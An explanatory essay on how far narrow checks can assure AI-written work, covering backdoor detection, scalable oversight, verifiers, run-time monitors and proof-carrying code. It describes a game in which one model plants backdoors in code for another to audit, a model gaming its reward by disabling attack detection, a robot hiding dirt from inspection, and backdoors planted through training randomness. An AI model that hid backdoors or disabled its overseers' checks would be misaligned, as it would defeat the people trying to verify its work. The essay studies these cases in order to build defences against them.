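# Overseeing only a narrow part of an AI model's work, such as checking its code for backdoors, and what that can guarantee

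## What it means to oversee only part of a model's work

Narrow oversight means checking only one part or property of an AI model's work. It is needed because models write programs, proofs and research plans that the people who asked for them cannot fully evaluate. Those people may still be able to answer a smaller question about the work. Researchers call the checker the overseer, which can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model.

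Suppose a company asks a model to write its payroll system, and the model delivers tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody on the staff has the time or skill to understand all of it, so the overseer doesn't try to judge whether the program is good and checks only whether it contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs chosen by whoever planted it. A backdoored payroll program could pay everyone correctly for years, then send a salary to the wrong account when it processes one particular employee number, called the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger, because a tester would have to try that number by chance.

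The company's predicament is common. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with "vibe coding", in which users describe software in ordinary language and a model builds it. The paper notes that reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise, and that flaws in the code easily distract a reviewer from checking whether the system is what the user wanted.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests backdoor detection as a game between two models. One model inserts a backdoor into a Python program from a set of competition-level problems. The other audits the program after the experimenters have removed all comments. The attacker wins only if the altered program still passes the original, hidden unit tests, gives a wrong output on an input that the attacker supplies, and does not arouse the auditor's suspicion. Because the attacker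 has to supply this trigger, the experimenters can always confirm that the backdoor works. The payroll company has no trigger to test with. Its problem is also harder because real attacks can spread over several files, whereas the researchers concede that their backdoors are often obvious to humans.

### The wider problem of scalable oversight

Narrow oversight is one response to the problem of scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define this problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. If a solution exists, they expect it to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models.

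An early illustration, from 2016, was an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants a result they would be happy with after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every cleaning, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on that signal by hiding the mess under the rug. The mistake is to treat "no visible dirt" as "clean". An overseer doing a narrow check may also look only for visible dirt, but concludes only that none is visible and infers nothing about what is under the rug.

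Most research on scalable oversight has the more ambitious aim of helping a weak overseer judge the whole of a strong model's answer. It often tests this by "sandwiching", which means choosing a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with an existing answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable chat assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and results from four people per task. It also measured average accuracy with an assistant that made mistakes but was not trying to deceive anyone, whereas an overseer looking for a backdoor has to worry about a rare failure that someone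 planted on purpose.

### Why judging might be easier than producing

An overseer who could not have written the payroll program can hope to check it only if checking takes less skill than writing. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that it generally does in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His formal argument comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. He also uses everyday examples: spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that training language models on human ratings of their outputs, a common method, already depends on this asymmetry.

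Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12, yet review committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This figure makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because committees that reject most submissions will agree fairly often by chance, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

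Leike lists some exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise one in encrypted data. When Leike repeated the point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member replied that digital signatures are the reverse, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Whether producing or checking is easier therefore depends partly on how people have set up the task. That is encouraging for narrow oversight, since an overseer who is free to choose what to check can look for a part that is easy to check.

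For code, though, the principle covers both confirming a reported bug and establishing that there are none, which are quite different jobs. Leike's example in the talk is a model that writes an entire code base, full of subtle bugs that humans would struggle to find. If a second model points to a line and supplies an input on which it misbehaves, a human can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. An overseer who wants assurance that the code has no backdoor has the harder job, because no single run can prove that, even though one run that triggers a backdoor is enough to prove it exists. Leike acknowledges that the second model may not find every problem.

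The experimental evidence is mixed as well. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites earlier work in which people found 50% more flaws when a model supplied critiques, but describes a weaker result for code. People judged whether programs were correct without running them, some with the help of a model trained to point out bugs. Those with help did better on average, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out chance, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'".

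In the 2022 essay, Leike concedes that work constructed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. He writes that an overseer who fears a trojan cannot simply run the code to see what happens, and that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. This is a large concession for anyone checking for backdoors, because a backdoor is by definition a deliberately hidden flaw.

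### Ruling out harm without understanding everything

A different hope is that the overseer only needs to understand the work well enough to rule out the dangerous cases. This idea grew out of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's writing on the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the problem using two agents. Agent A takes an action, and agent B has to estimate how good it was. If A knows something about the action that B does not, B's estimate may be badly wrong, judged by what A knows. Letting B see A's thought processes would solve this, but B would then have to know something about how A thinks.

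Christiano describes a model that defends a computer system and earns reward whenever the system's owner sees no sign of an attack. The model can earn the same reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. Watching the traffic does not help an owner who cannot interpret it, because a harmful sequence of bits can look like any other.

A system's failures can be malign, where it uses its abilities to do damage, or benign, where it is merely incompetent. For example, a payroll program can be mediocre but contain no backdoor. Avoiding malign failures may be an "easy" property, meaning that a model can stay well clear of them and still do its job. If so, it could be feasible to verify that a model avoids malign failures even where it isn't feasible to verify that it performs well.

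Christiano was asked whether an overseer needs to understand only enough to make sure that nothing malign is going on. He answered that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", which is a stricter requirement but still less than understanding everything. For example, a statistician who fits a straight line to data probably learns everything the fitted line "knows", although working out the same line by hand would have taken much more work.

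Christiano also thought these methods were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model under review, and hoped to build such an overseer by combining many calls to a weaker system. The payroll company, by contrast, is less capable than the model it oversees. Without the advantage of greater intelligence, a weaker overseer has to choose a property simple enough for it to check. Critics have doubted that "avoid catastrophe" is ever that simple, since in a large project it depends on all the reasoning involved. Others object that the overseer would have to list every class of attack in advance.

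### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee from a narrow check has four parts. If check C passes, then property P holds for scope S, provided that the trusted base T works. The scope is the part of the work that the check covers, and the trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the check's result to be reliable. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, similarly asks developers first to define the systems and infrastructure they plan to deploy, and then to replace the vague claim that nothing catastrophic will happen with concrete ones, such as that the model's weights will not leave the server.

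In the payroll case, C might be an AI reviewer that reads the code and raises no alarm. P is the absence of backdoors, and S is the set of source files the model delivered. T includes the reviewer, the compiler that turns the source into a running program, the libraries the program calls and the machine it runs on. The full sentence is then "If the reviewer raises no alarm, these source files contain no backdoor, provided that the reviewer, compiler, libraries and machine all work as they should."

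Even with this guarantee, a program that passes review may calculate everyone's tax wrongly, since an honest mistake is not a backdoor. The guarantee also doesn't cover work outside S, such as an installation script the model wrote alongside the program or anything else it did that week. And a program that the reviewer flags may have no backdoor, because the guarantee applies only to programs that pass.

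The hardest missing piece to supply is P, the property being checked. Payroll programs often treat particular inputs differently, such as those for retired staff or test accounts. To tell a backdoor from a feature, the overseer needs a specification, which is an exact statement of P. Engels and colleagues had a workable substitute because every program in their game came with tests and a correct output, but the company has only the request it typed in.

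"Provided that the reviewer works" is also a matter of degree, because real reviewers miss some backdoors and flag some clean code. For example, a reviewer might examine 1,000 programs, 20 of them backdoored, and flag 16 of the 20 along with 49 of the 980 clean ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The exact statement of the property that a check or proof is about | "Each salary goes only to the account on file for that employee" |
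| Soundness | A check is sound if it never passes work that lacks the property | A checker for "never connects to the internet" that rejects every program for which it cannot rule a connection out |
| Recall | The share of real faults that a check finds | 16 of 20 backdoored programs, or 80% |
| False positive rate | The share of clean items that a check wrongly flags | 49 of 980 clean programs, or 5% |
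| Precision | The share of flagged items that are real faults | 16 of 65 flagged programs, or about 25% |
| Trusted base | Everything that must work correctly for the verdict to hold | The compiler that translates the reviewed source code |

Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. Recall and the false positive rate are not enough to calculate the chance that a passed program has a backdoor, because that chance also depends on b, the share of all programs that have one. If r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of passed programs that still contain a backdoor is b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]. In the example this is 4 in 935, or about 0.4%. If the model had planted backdoors in half of its programs, about 17% of those passed would contain one, even with the same reviewer error rates. The company does not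 know b, which more or less reflects the model's intentions.

### Proof, measurement and reassurance

People use the word "checked" for assurances of very different strength. In a proved guarantee, passing the check establishes the property for every possible input, as long as the tools and assumptions behind it are correct. For example, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in the programming language Lean. A reader can accept the proof without following the argument or trusting Claude, but must trust Lean's proof checker, the program that decides whether a formal proof is valid, and confirm that the statement it checked really is Fermat's.

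A detection rate measured in an experiment, such as an auditor's record in the backdoor game, holds for the kinds of fault and attacker in that experiment. How far it applies beyond them is a matter of judgement. Leike gives this warning about the bug-finding model in the 2024 talk. The model became markedly less likely to miss a bug, but the test bugs came from the same source as those in its training, so a good score was to be expected. Experimenters also find it difficult to make planted faults look natural.

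When an experienced engineer reads through the code and sees nothing odd, the company gets informal reassurance. This is worth something, but it comes with no error rate and no statement of what the engineer would have caught. Leike's 2022 essay has an example of how it can fail. Someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used during its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this would read the training code carefully, miss the flaw and approve the code.

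## Which properties a narrow check can settle

An overseer can easily check some properties of work that it couldn't produce itself. One example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, describe a case where Alice, who has little computing power, sends two large matrices A and B to Bob, who has much more. He returns a matrix C, which should be the product of A and B. Alice could check C by multiplying A and B herself, but that would make Bob's help unnecessary.

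In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, Alice flips a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br), and separately computes Cr. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they agree, she can repeat the test with fresh coin flips until she is satisfied.

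Multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in school takes n³ multiplications. A round of Freivalds' test needs only three products of a matrix with a column (Raskhodnikova, 2022, lecture course *Randomness in Computing*), and each of those takes n² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 300 million multiplications per round instead of a trillion.

The test never rejects a correct product, and it passes a wrong one with probability at most 1/2 per round. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j. The test detects an error in row i if a certain sum is non-zero, and the j-th coin flip determines whether that sum includes a particular non-zero number. For any given results of the other flips, the sum can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes of the j-th flip, so at least half of all possible columns r expose the error. After k independent rounds, a wrong product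 passes with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

A small case shows the test at work. Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but Bob's answer is C = [[19,22],[43,51]], with one wrong entry. Alice's two coin flips can come out in four ways:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
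| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The test is not strictly sound, since it can pass a wrong product. But its error bound is much stronger than a detection rate from an experiment, because it covers every possible error. In Bennett and colleagues' scenario, errors come from noise on the line. The bound would also hold if Bob were cheating and had picked the error that was hardest to find, provided he committed to C before Alice flipped her coins.

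The test is also far more likely than a spot check to find a single error. If one entry in a million-entry matrix is wrong, recalculating an entry at random finds the error one time in a million. Freivalds' test finds it at least half the time, because each number in Cr combines a whole row of C.

Checking a matrix product also takes less computation than any known way of producing it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the lowest achievable exponent is 9/4. Many researchers had expected better methods to bring multiplication down to about n² steps, which would leave the test with almost no advantage on very large matrices. Maier adds that the Lean version covers only methods that do not divide, and that no specialist had publicly assessed the full argument by the end of that month.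 In December the auditing project Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, and two separate proof checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). If the result holds, checking will always keep a modest advantage, growing as the fourth root of n, which is 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows. In practice Alice avoids much more computation than that, because nobody can use the methods that come close to 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one explicitly and describes its hidden constants as enormous.

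### Checking an output or checking the program

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed tests of this sort into a general approach called program checking. As Mori and Itoh summarise the definition, a checker for a function f receives an input x and a program P meant to compute f, and it may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must answer "correct" with high probability. If P gives the wrong answer on x, the checker must answer "incorrect" with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either answer, so "correct" provides assurance only about P's output on x, not about P as a whole.

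This limitation also makes Alice's job easier. Suppose Bob's program contains a backdoor that corrupts the product whenever a certain number appears in A. If she tests every product she receives, she will almost certainly catch the corruption the first time it happens, without having to look for the trigger or even see the code. However, her test would not detect a backdoor that returned the right product and also sent a copy of her matrices to a competitor.

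The payroll company from the previous section could protect itself in the same way if it had a quick, exact test of whether a month's payments were right. It would have to run it every month, before the money left the account. Nobody has such a test for much of what people ask AI models to produce, so the overseer has to examine the program itself.

### Rice's theorem

Judging in advance what a program will do is much harder than checking one of its outputs. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. A semantic property is about what a program does, whereas a syntactic property is about its text, such as whether the word "connect" occurs in it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

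The theorem builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect tool for deciding whether a program ever connects to the internet. For any program Q that does not use the network, they could write a new program that runs Q first and then connects to the internet. The new program connects only if Q stops, so they could use the tool to determine, for every such Q, whether it stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

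It may still be possible to check the payroll program. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to judge. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited and a checker could in principle work through every state the machine can be in. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so checking them all isn't feasible.

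Overseers have three ways around the theorem. They can accept only programs from a class simple enough to analyse. They can demand a proof along with the program, so that the writer has to find the argument and the overseer has the easier job of checking it. Or they can tolerate false alarms by using a tool that rejects every program it cannot clear. Such a tool can still be sound, because its only mistakes are rejections of good programs. Many everyday bug-finding tools also give up soundness, missing some faults to avoid giving users too many warnings.

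### The eBPF verifier in Linux

The best-known check of this kind is probably the one in Linux, which combines restriction with false alarms. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the whole machine, so a faulty or malicious program inside it can do almost anything. Linux lets companies run their own code in the kernel through eBPF, a small instruction set for such programs. They use it, for example, to balance network traffic or monitor performance.

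Before the kernel loads such a program, it analyses the program with the eBPF verifier, which runs on billions of devices. According to Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, the verifier checks that the program stops after a finite number of instructions, that its memory accesses are safe, and that it touches only a permitted subset of the kernel's memory and functions. The verifier doesn't check whether the program does its job, so a traffic filter that throws away legitimate messages can pass.

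The verifier has to cover every possible run without trying them all, so it works with ranges of values. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) explains this technique, called abstract interpretation. If a variable can be 1, 4 or 6, the analysis records the range from 1 to 6, which takes less space but also includes 2, 3 and 5. It then works out how each instruction changes the ranges. For example, adding a value between 2 and 5 to a value between 10 and 20 gives a value between 12 and 25. If an addition could exceed the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the verifier records that the result could be any 64-bit number.

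Let f be the real operation and g the corresponding operation on ranges. g is sound if, for all ranges a₁ and a₂, f(x₁, x₂) lies in g(a₁, a₂) whenever x₁ lies in a₁ and x₂ lies in a₂. The recorded range may be too wide, but it must include every value the program can produce.

Ranges that are too wide cause needless rejections. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, y is 10 − x, and a program uses x + y to pick an entry from a table with 11 entries, numbered 0 to 10. The sum is always 10, so the program is safe. But an analysis that tracks only ranges puts both x and y between 0 and 10, so it allows for a sum as high as 20 and rejects the program. The programmer then has to rewrite correct code, perhaps by adding a test that can never fail, until the verifier can prove it safe.

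To avoid some of these rejections, the verifier keeps five descriptions of each value. Four are ranges, which treat the value as a signed or unsigned number of 32 or 64 bits. The fifth records which bits must be 0, which must be 1 and which could be either. Combining two descriptions can rule out more values than either does alone. For example, if a value is from 3 to 5 and is also even, it must be 4.

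Combining the descriptions made the verifier more useful but harder to get right. The kernel's code mixes the arithmetic on each description with the steps that combine them, and its developers had offered no proof that the results were sound. If the verifier records that a value is at most 10 when it can be 11, it may approve a program that reads or overwrites memory belonging to the rest of the kernel. Vishwanathan and colleagues note that this part of the verifier, only about 2,100 lines long, had caused several high-profile security vulnerabilities.

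Agni, a tool, translates the verifier's source code into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check whether each operation is sound. Across 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, it found 27 previously unknown bugs. For about 97% of the unsound cases, it could also generate a program of at most three instructions on which the recorded values differed from the real ones. Later patches, written for other reasons, had already removed the bugs, and Agni proved that the value tracking in the newest of the 16 versions was sound.

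That proof relied on a lucky feature of the code, a shared clean-up step at the end of every operation. Shachnai and colleagues examined six operations in isolation (the logical "and", "or" and "xor", each in a 32-bit and a 64-bit form) and found them unsound. No actual program could exploit the errors, because the clean-up step prevented the inputs that would have caused trouble, but a future change to that step could have exposed them. As the kernel's developers made the step more complicated, the time Agni needed grew from hours to weeks, and some runs never finished. The researchers repaired the six operations so that they could verify each one separately from the clean-up step, and the developers accepted the repairs. Agni could then verify the kernel versions up to 6.8.

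The eBPF verifier is therefore strong evidence that a narrow check can work at very large scale on code from untrusted sources. It also shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the trusted base being correct. People relied on the verifier for years while it contained errors of the kind it was meant to prevent. Agni's proofs cover only the tracking of values, not the rest of the verifier or the compiler that turns an approved program into machine code.

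### Safety properties and what a monitor can enforce

An overseer who cannot predict what a program will do may still be able to watch it run and step in. Whether this works depends on the property the overseer wants to enforce. Computer scientists call a property a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment in a run and nothing later can undo it. "Never connects to the internet" is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as a connection opens. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety", but it covers any rule of this form, however trivial.

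By contrast, an observer can never declare that a program has broken the rule "every employee eventually gets paid", because the payment might still be on its way. Properties like this, which require something good to happen eventually, are called liveness properties. Adding a deadline often makes violations detectable. "Every employee gets paid by the 28th" is a safety property, because a run that reaches the 29th with someone unpaid has broken it.

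In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that safety properties are the only ones that can be enforced by a run-time monitor that observes the steps of a single run and halts the program before a step that would break the rule. Whether the monitor halts a run depends only on the steps so far, so it must halt every run that begins the same way. It can therefore enforce only rules whose violations are settled by some definite step, which is the definition of a safety property. It can't enforce every safety property, because some concern events that it can't observe or can't prevent. Monitors that can also change or insert steps can enforce somewhat more.

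Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a monitor, which doesn't have to predict what the program will do. The payroll company could place one between the program and the bank to compare every payment with the account on file for that employee. It would stop the redirected salary even if nobody suspected a backdoor. The company would have to make sure the program couldn't change the list of accounts. It would also need a plan for paying employees if the monitor stopped the payroll run halfway through.

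Network access is even simpler to control. The operating system can refuse all connections for any program, including one that nobody has read.

### Secrecy and other properties of many runs

Some important requirements concern how a program's output changes between runs. Suppose the payroll program prints reference numbers on a public list of payments, and one employee's number ends in 4. If changing only that employee's salary turns the 4 into a 7, the program is leaking information about salaries. An observer would have to compare two runs to notice, because neither digit looks wrong on its own.

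Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named requirements of this sort hyperproperties. Each run meets or breaks an ordinary property by itself, whereas a hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a program can produce. A simple version of secrecy requires that, for any public input p and any two secrets s and s′, the program gives the same public output on (s, p) and (s′, p). A single pair of runs can prove a leak, but proving that there is none requires covering every possible pair.

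Since a monitor of Schneider's type follows one run at a time, it can't enforce secrecy exactly. It can enforce a cruder rule that guarantees secrecy and is a safety property, such as "after reading a salary, the program may not write anything public". This rule also blocks harmless output, such as a message that the payroll run has finished, so the overseer must again accept false alarms in exchange for certainty.

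Even the crude rule protects only the outputs someone thought to list. If large salaries take longer to process, anyone who can time the program learns something about the salaries without seeing its output. The specification therefore has to define what an outsider can observe. It also has to allow information the company wants to publish, such as its total wage bill, which depends on the salaries too.

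### Where "contains no backdoor" belongs

It can be easy to show that a program contains a backdoor, because running it once on the trigger is enough, as in Engels and colleagues' game.

A program has no backdoor only if no possible input triggers one. Even a program that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 quintillion. If only one of them is the trigger, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting it. At a billion tests per second, a year of testing has about a 0.17% chance of finding it, and trying every input takes about 585 years. A payroll program would run far more slowly, and at a thousand tests per second the full search would take 585 million years.

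A very large cluster could shorten these times. A million machines that each ran a billion tests per second would get through all 2⁶⁴ inputs in about five hours. But whoever plants a backdoor can easily choose a longer trigger, and each extra bit doubles the number of inputs to test. With a 128-bit trigger, the same machines would need more than ten thousand trillion years.

Random testing fails here, although random coin flips worked well for Alice. Matrix multiplication has a rigid structure, so one wrong entry in C changes the result for at least half of the columns she might pick. But an ordinary program can treat each input separately, so it can be wrong on one input and right on all the others, and testing those others gives no evidence of the error.

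Reading the code is often more promising than running it. If a program treats one employee number differently, that special case has to appear somewhere in the code, and a reader may spot it without knowing the number in advance. This depends on how well the writer has hidden it, and cryptographers have proved that some triggers can be hidden even from an expert who has the full code.

A check that looks only at the program also can't always tell a backdoor from a mistake, even with unlimited computing power, because whether code is a backdoor depends on what somebody intended. Suppose the payroll program ignores the usual limit on payments for employee number 99999. The code would be the same whether a programmer added this for testing and forgot to remove it or added it in order to steal.

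The company can avoid this problem by checking for something more exact. If it could state the correct output for every input, and had a proof that the program always produces it, no backdoor could alter a payment. The proof would also rule out honest mistakes, which is more than the company set out to establish. Even so, this claim is easier to settle because it is about the program's behaviour and not about anyone's intentions. The proof can't rule out a backdoor that acts outside the stated outputs, for instance by opening a network connection or slowing the program down.

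Most users of AI-written software have no such statement of what is correct. They can still check or enforce a few rules that matter most, like the one about accounts on file. This protects them against some of the things a backdoor might do, but it doesn't show whether the program contains one.

### Six properties compared

Good research judgement is at the far end of the scale, among the qualities that nobody has managed to state exactly, so an overseer has no property P to write into the guarantee. A company that asks a model for a research plan can check that the arithmetic is right and that the data sets exist. But experts disagree about whether a plan tackles the right question, and the outcome may not settle it even years later, since a sensible experiment can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck.

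The table compares this with the other properties discussed above. Each entry assumes that the trusted base works.

| Property | How far a narrow check can settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Fully, for programs in a restricted form | A sound tool can track every possible value, though it will reject some safe programs |
| Stated input-output behaviour | Fully for a single output if a quick test exists; for all inputs, only with a proof or an exhaustive search | The specification is exact, but ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried |
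| No network access | Fully, while the program runs under control | Opening a connection is a definite event that the operating system can block |
| No secret leakage | Partly | Secrecy depends on comparing runs; a stricter rule can guarantee it for listed outputs, but not for channels that nobody listed |
| No backdoor | Presence fully, once someone finds a trigger; absence only for effects that an exact specification covers | Absence is a claim about all inputs, and the word also refers to intent |
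| Good research judgement | Hardly at all | Nobody has an exact statement of it, and results are a slow and unreliable guide |

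## Proofs that a small program can check

An overseer who needs certainty about every possible input can have the model do the hard part, which is writing a formal proof that its code has a certain property. The model delivers the proof with the code, and a small program, called the proof checker or kernel, checks each step.

Suppose the payroll company caps each payment at $5,000. The model writes a function pay(e, x), which takes an employee number e and the amount due x and returns the smaller of x and 5,000. The proof must show that pay(e, x) ≤ 5,000 for all e and x. If x is at most 5,000, the function returns x, which is within the limit. If x is larger, the function returns 5,000. The kernel checks that these two cases cover every x and that each step follows from an accepted rule of logic. It never runs the function, so the number of possible inputs doesn't matter.

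Suppose the model adds a hidden exception so that employee 99999 receives x in full. The proof then needs a third case, which requires showing that 9,000 ≤ 5,000 when x is 9,000. Valid steps cannot prove this false inequality, so the model cannot write a proof that a correct kernel will accept, however well it disguises the exception in the code.

George Necula worked out this idea for untrusted software in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. A typical use was an operating system that accepts small programs from strangers. The procedure has five steps:

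1. The overseer publishes a rule that all code must obey, such as "never read memory outside this region".
2. The author writes the code and a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both.
3. A tool on the overseer's side works out from the delivered code exactly which formula must be true for the code to obey the rule.
4. The kernel checks whether the proof establishes that formula.
5. If it does, the overseer runs the code.

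Because the formula comes from the delivered code, an author can't substitute a valid proof about some other program. If someone tampers with the package in transit, the overseer rejects it unless the proof still matches the code, in which case the altered code still obeys the rule.

With proof-carrying code, the code's author supplies the reasons it is safe, which the eBPF verifier has to work out itself. This lets the method avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem. Checking those reasons usually takes little computation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, by the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), reports that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the Lean language, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that a new kernel checks the whole library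 in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Writing the proofs used to take too much work for most software. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. Claude wrote the 13 million lines of its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Software proofs now take less work too. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten AI agents that built a small programming language and proved 52 theorems about it in a weekend, while de Moura wrote none of the code.

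The overseer still has to trust the kernel, the statement and whatever runs the code, and researchers have found faults in all three.

### A compression library with a proof

In one of the best-documented cases of an AI model delivering both code and proof, Claude wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude do this with minimal guidance. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format. This version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated key properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, unfinished when the essay appeared in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

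According to the main theorem, if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompress the result, you get exactly the original data back. The size limit came from a shortcut in Claude's proof, and the essay suggests that a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a later version of the theorem, shown on slides about Lean, the caller sets the limit.

This theorem rules out any backdoor in the compressor that would corrupt a file under a gigabyte in a way that survives decompression. But it doesn't require the compressor to make files smaller, so a pair of programs that each copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, whereas a decompression program often has to read files from elsewhere. The evidence that lean-zip makes files smaller and can read compressed files from other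 sources comes from other theorems and from the test suite.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend spent trying to break the verified program by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. The experimenter gave the job to a Claude agent after removing all theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers executed the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours, covering compression, decompression and several archive formats. The agent also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib.

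The search turned up no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. Claude had proved nothing about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, miscalculated how much memory to set aside for extremely large requests. It could reserve a very small space and then let the program write far more data into it. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

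The clean result for the verified code is impressive, because C programs of this kind have had memory faults for decades. The theorems may explain only part of it, though, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the original data back. The Claude agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system with ruling out whole classes of memory fault. Ordinary Lean code without theorems might therefore have done nearly as well on this test.

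### Where other verified software has failed

The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that its main translation steps preserve the behaviour of the program being compiled. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time, but none in its verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time.

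In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three larger systems whose developers had proved them correct. All three were distributed systems, which run across several machines and have to keep working when some of them fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

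In each case the proofs held for the parts they covered. That helps an overseer decide where to spend the remaining effort, but a user of one of the distributed systems would have had little reason to care whether a proof covered the part that failed.

The gap is wider when the proof is about a model of the program instead of the program itself. Lean-zip avoids this because Lean is both a programming language and a proof language, so the theorem is about the same code that the compiler translates. Crichton (2026) points out in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* that many verification tools work differently. An engineer can prove that a design for keeping several computers in agreement is correct even though the code that implements it contains a mistake.

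*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a large project to prove theorems about CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. CPython is written mostly in C. AI agents copied its functions line by line into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. Before trying to prove anything, the agents checked that each copy matched the original by running both on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 the project had covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. The project is clearly useful for finding bugs, but a proof about a copy applies to CPython only if the two behave alike, and the evidence for that is a large set of tests. The copy could be missing a special case that none of the test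 inputs triggered.

### Proved, but not what was meant

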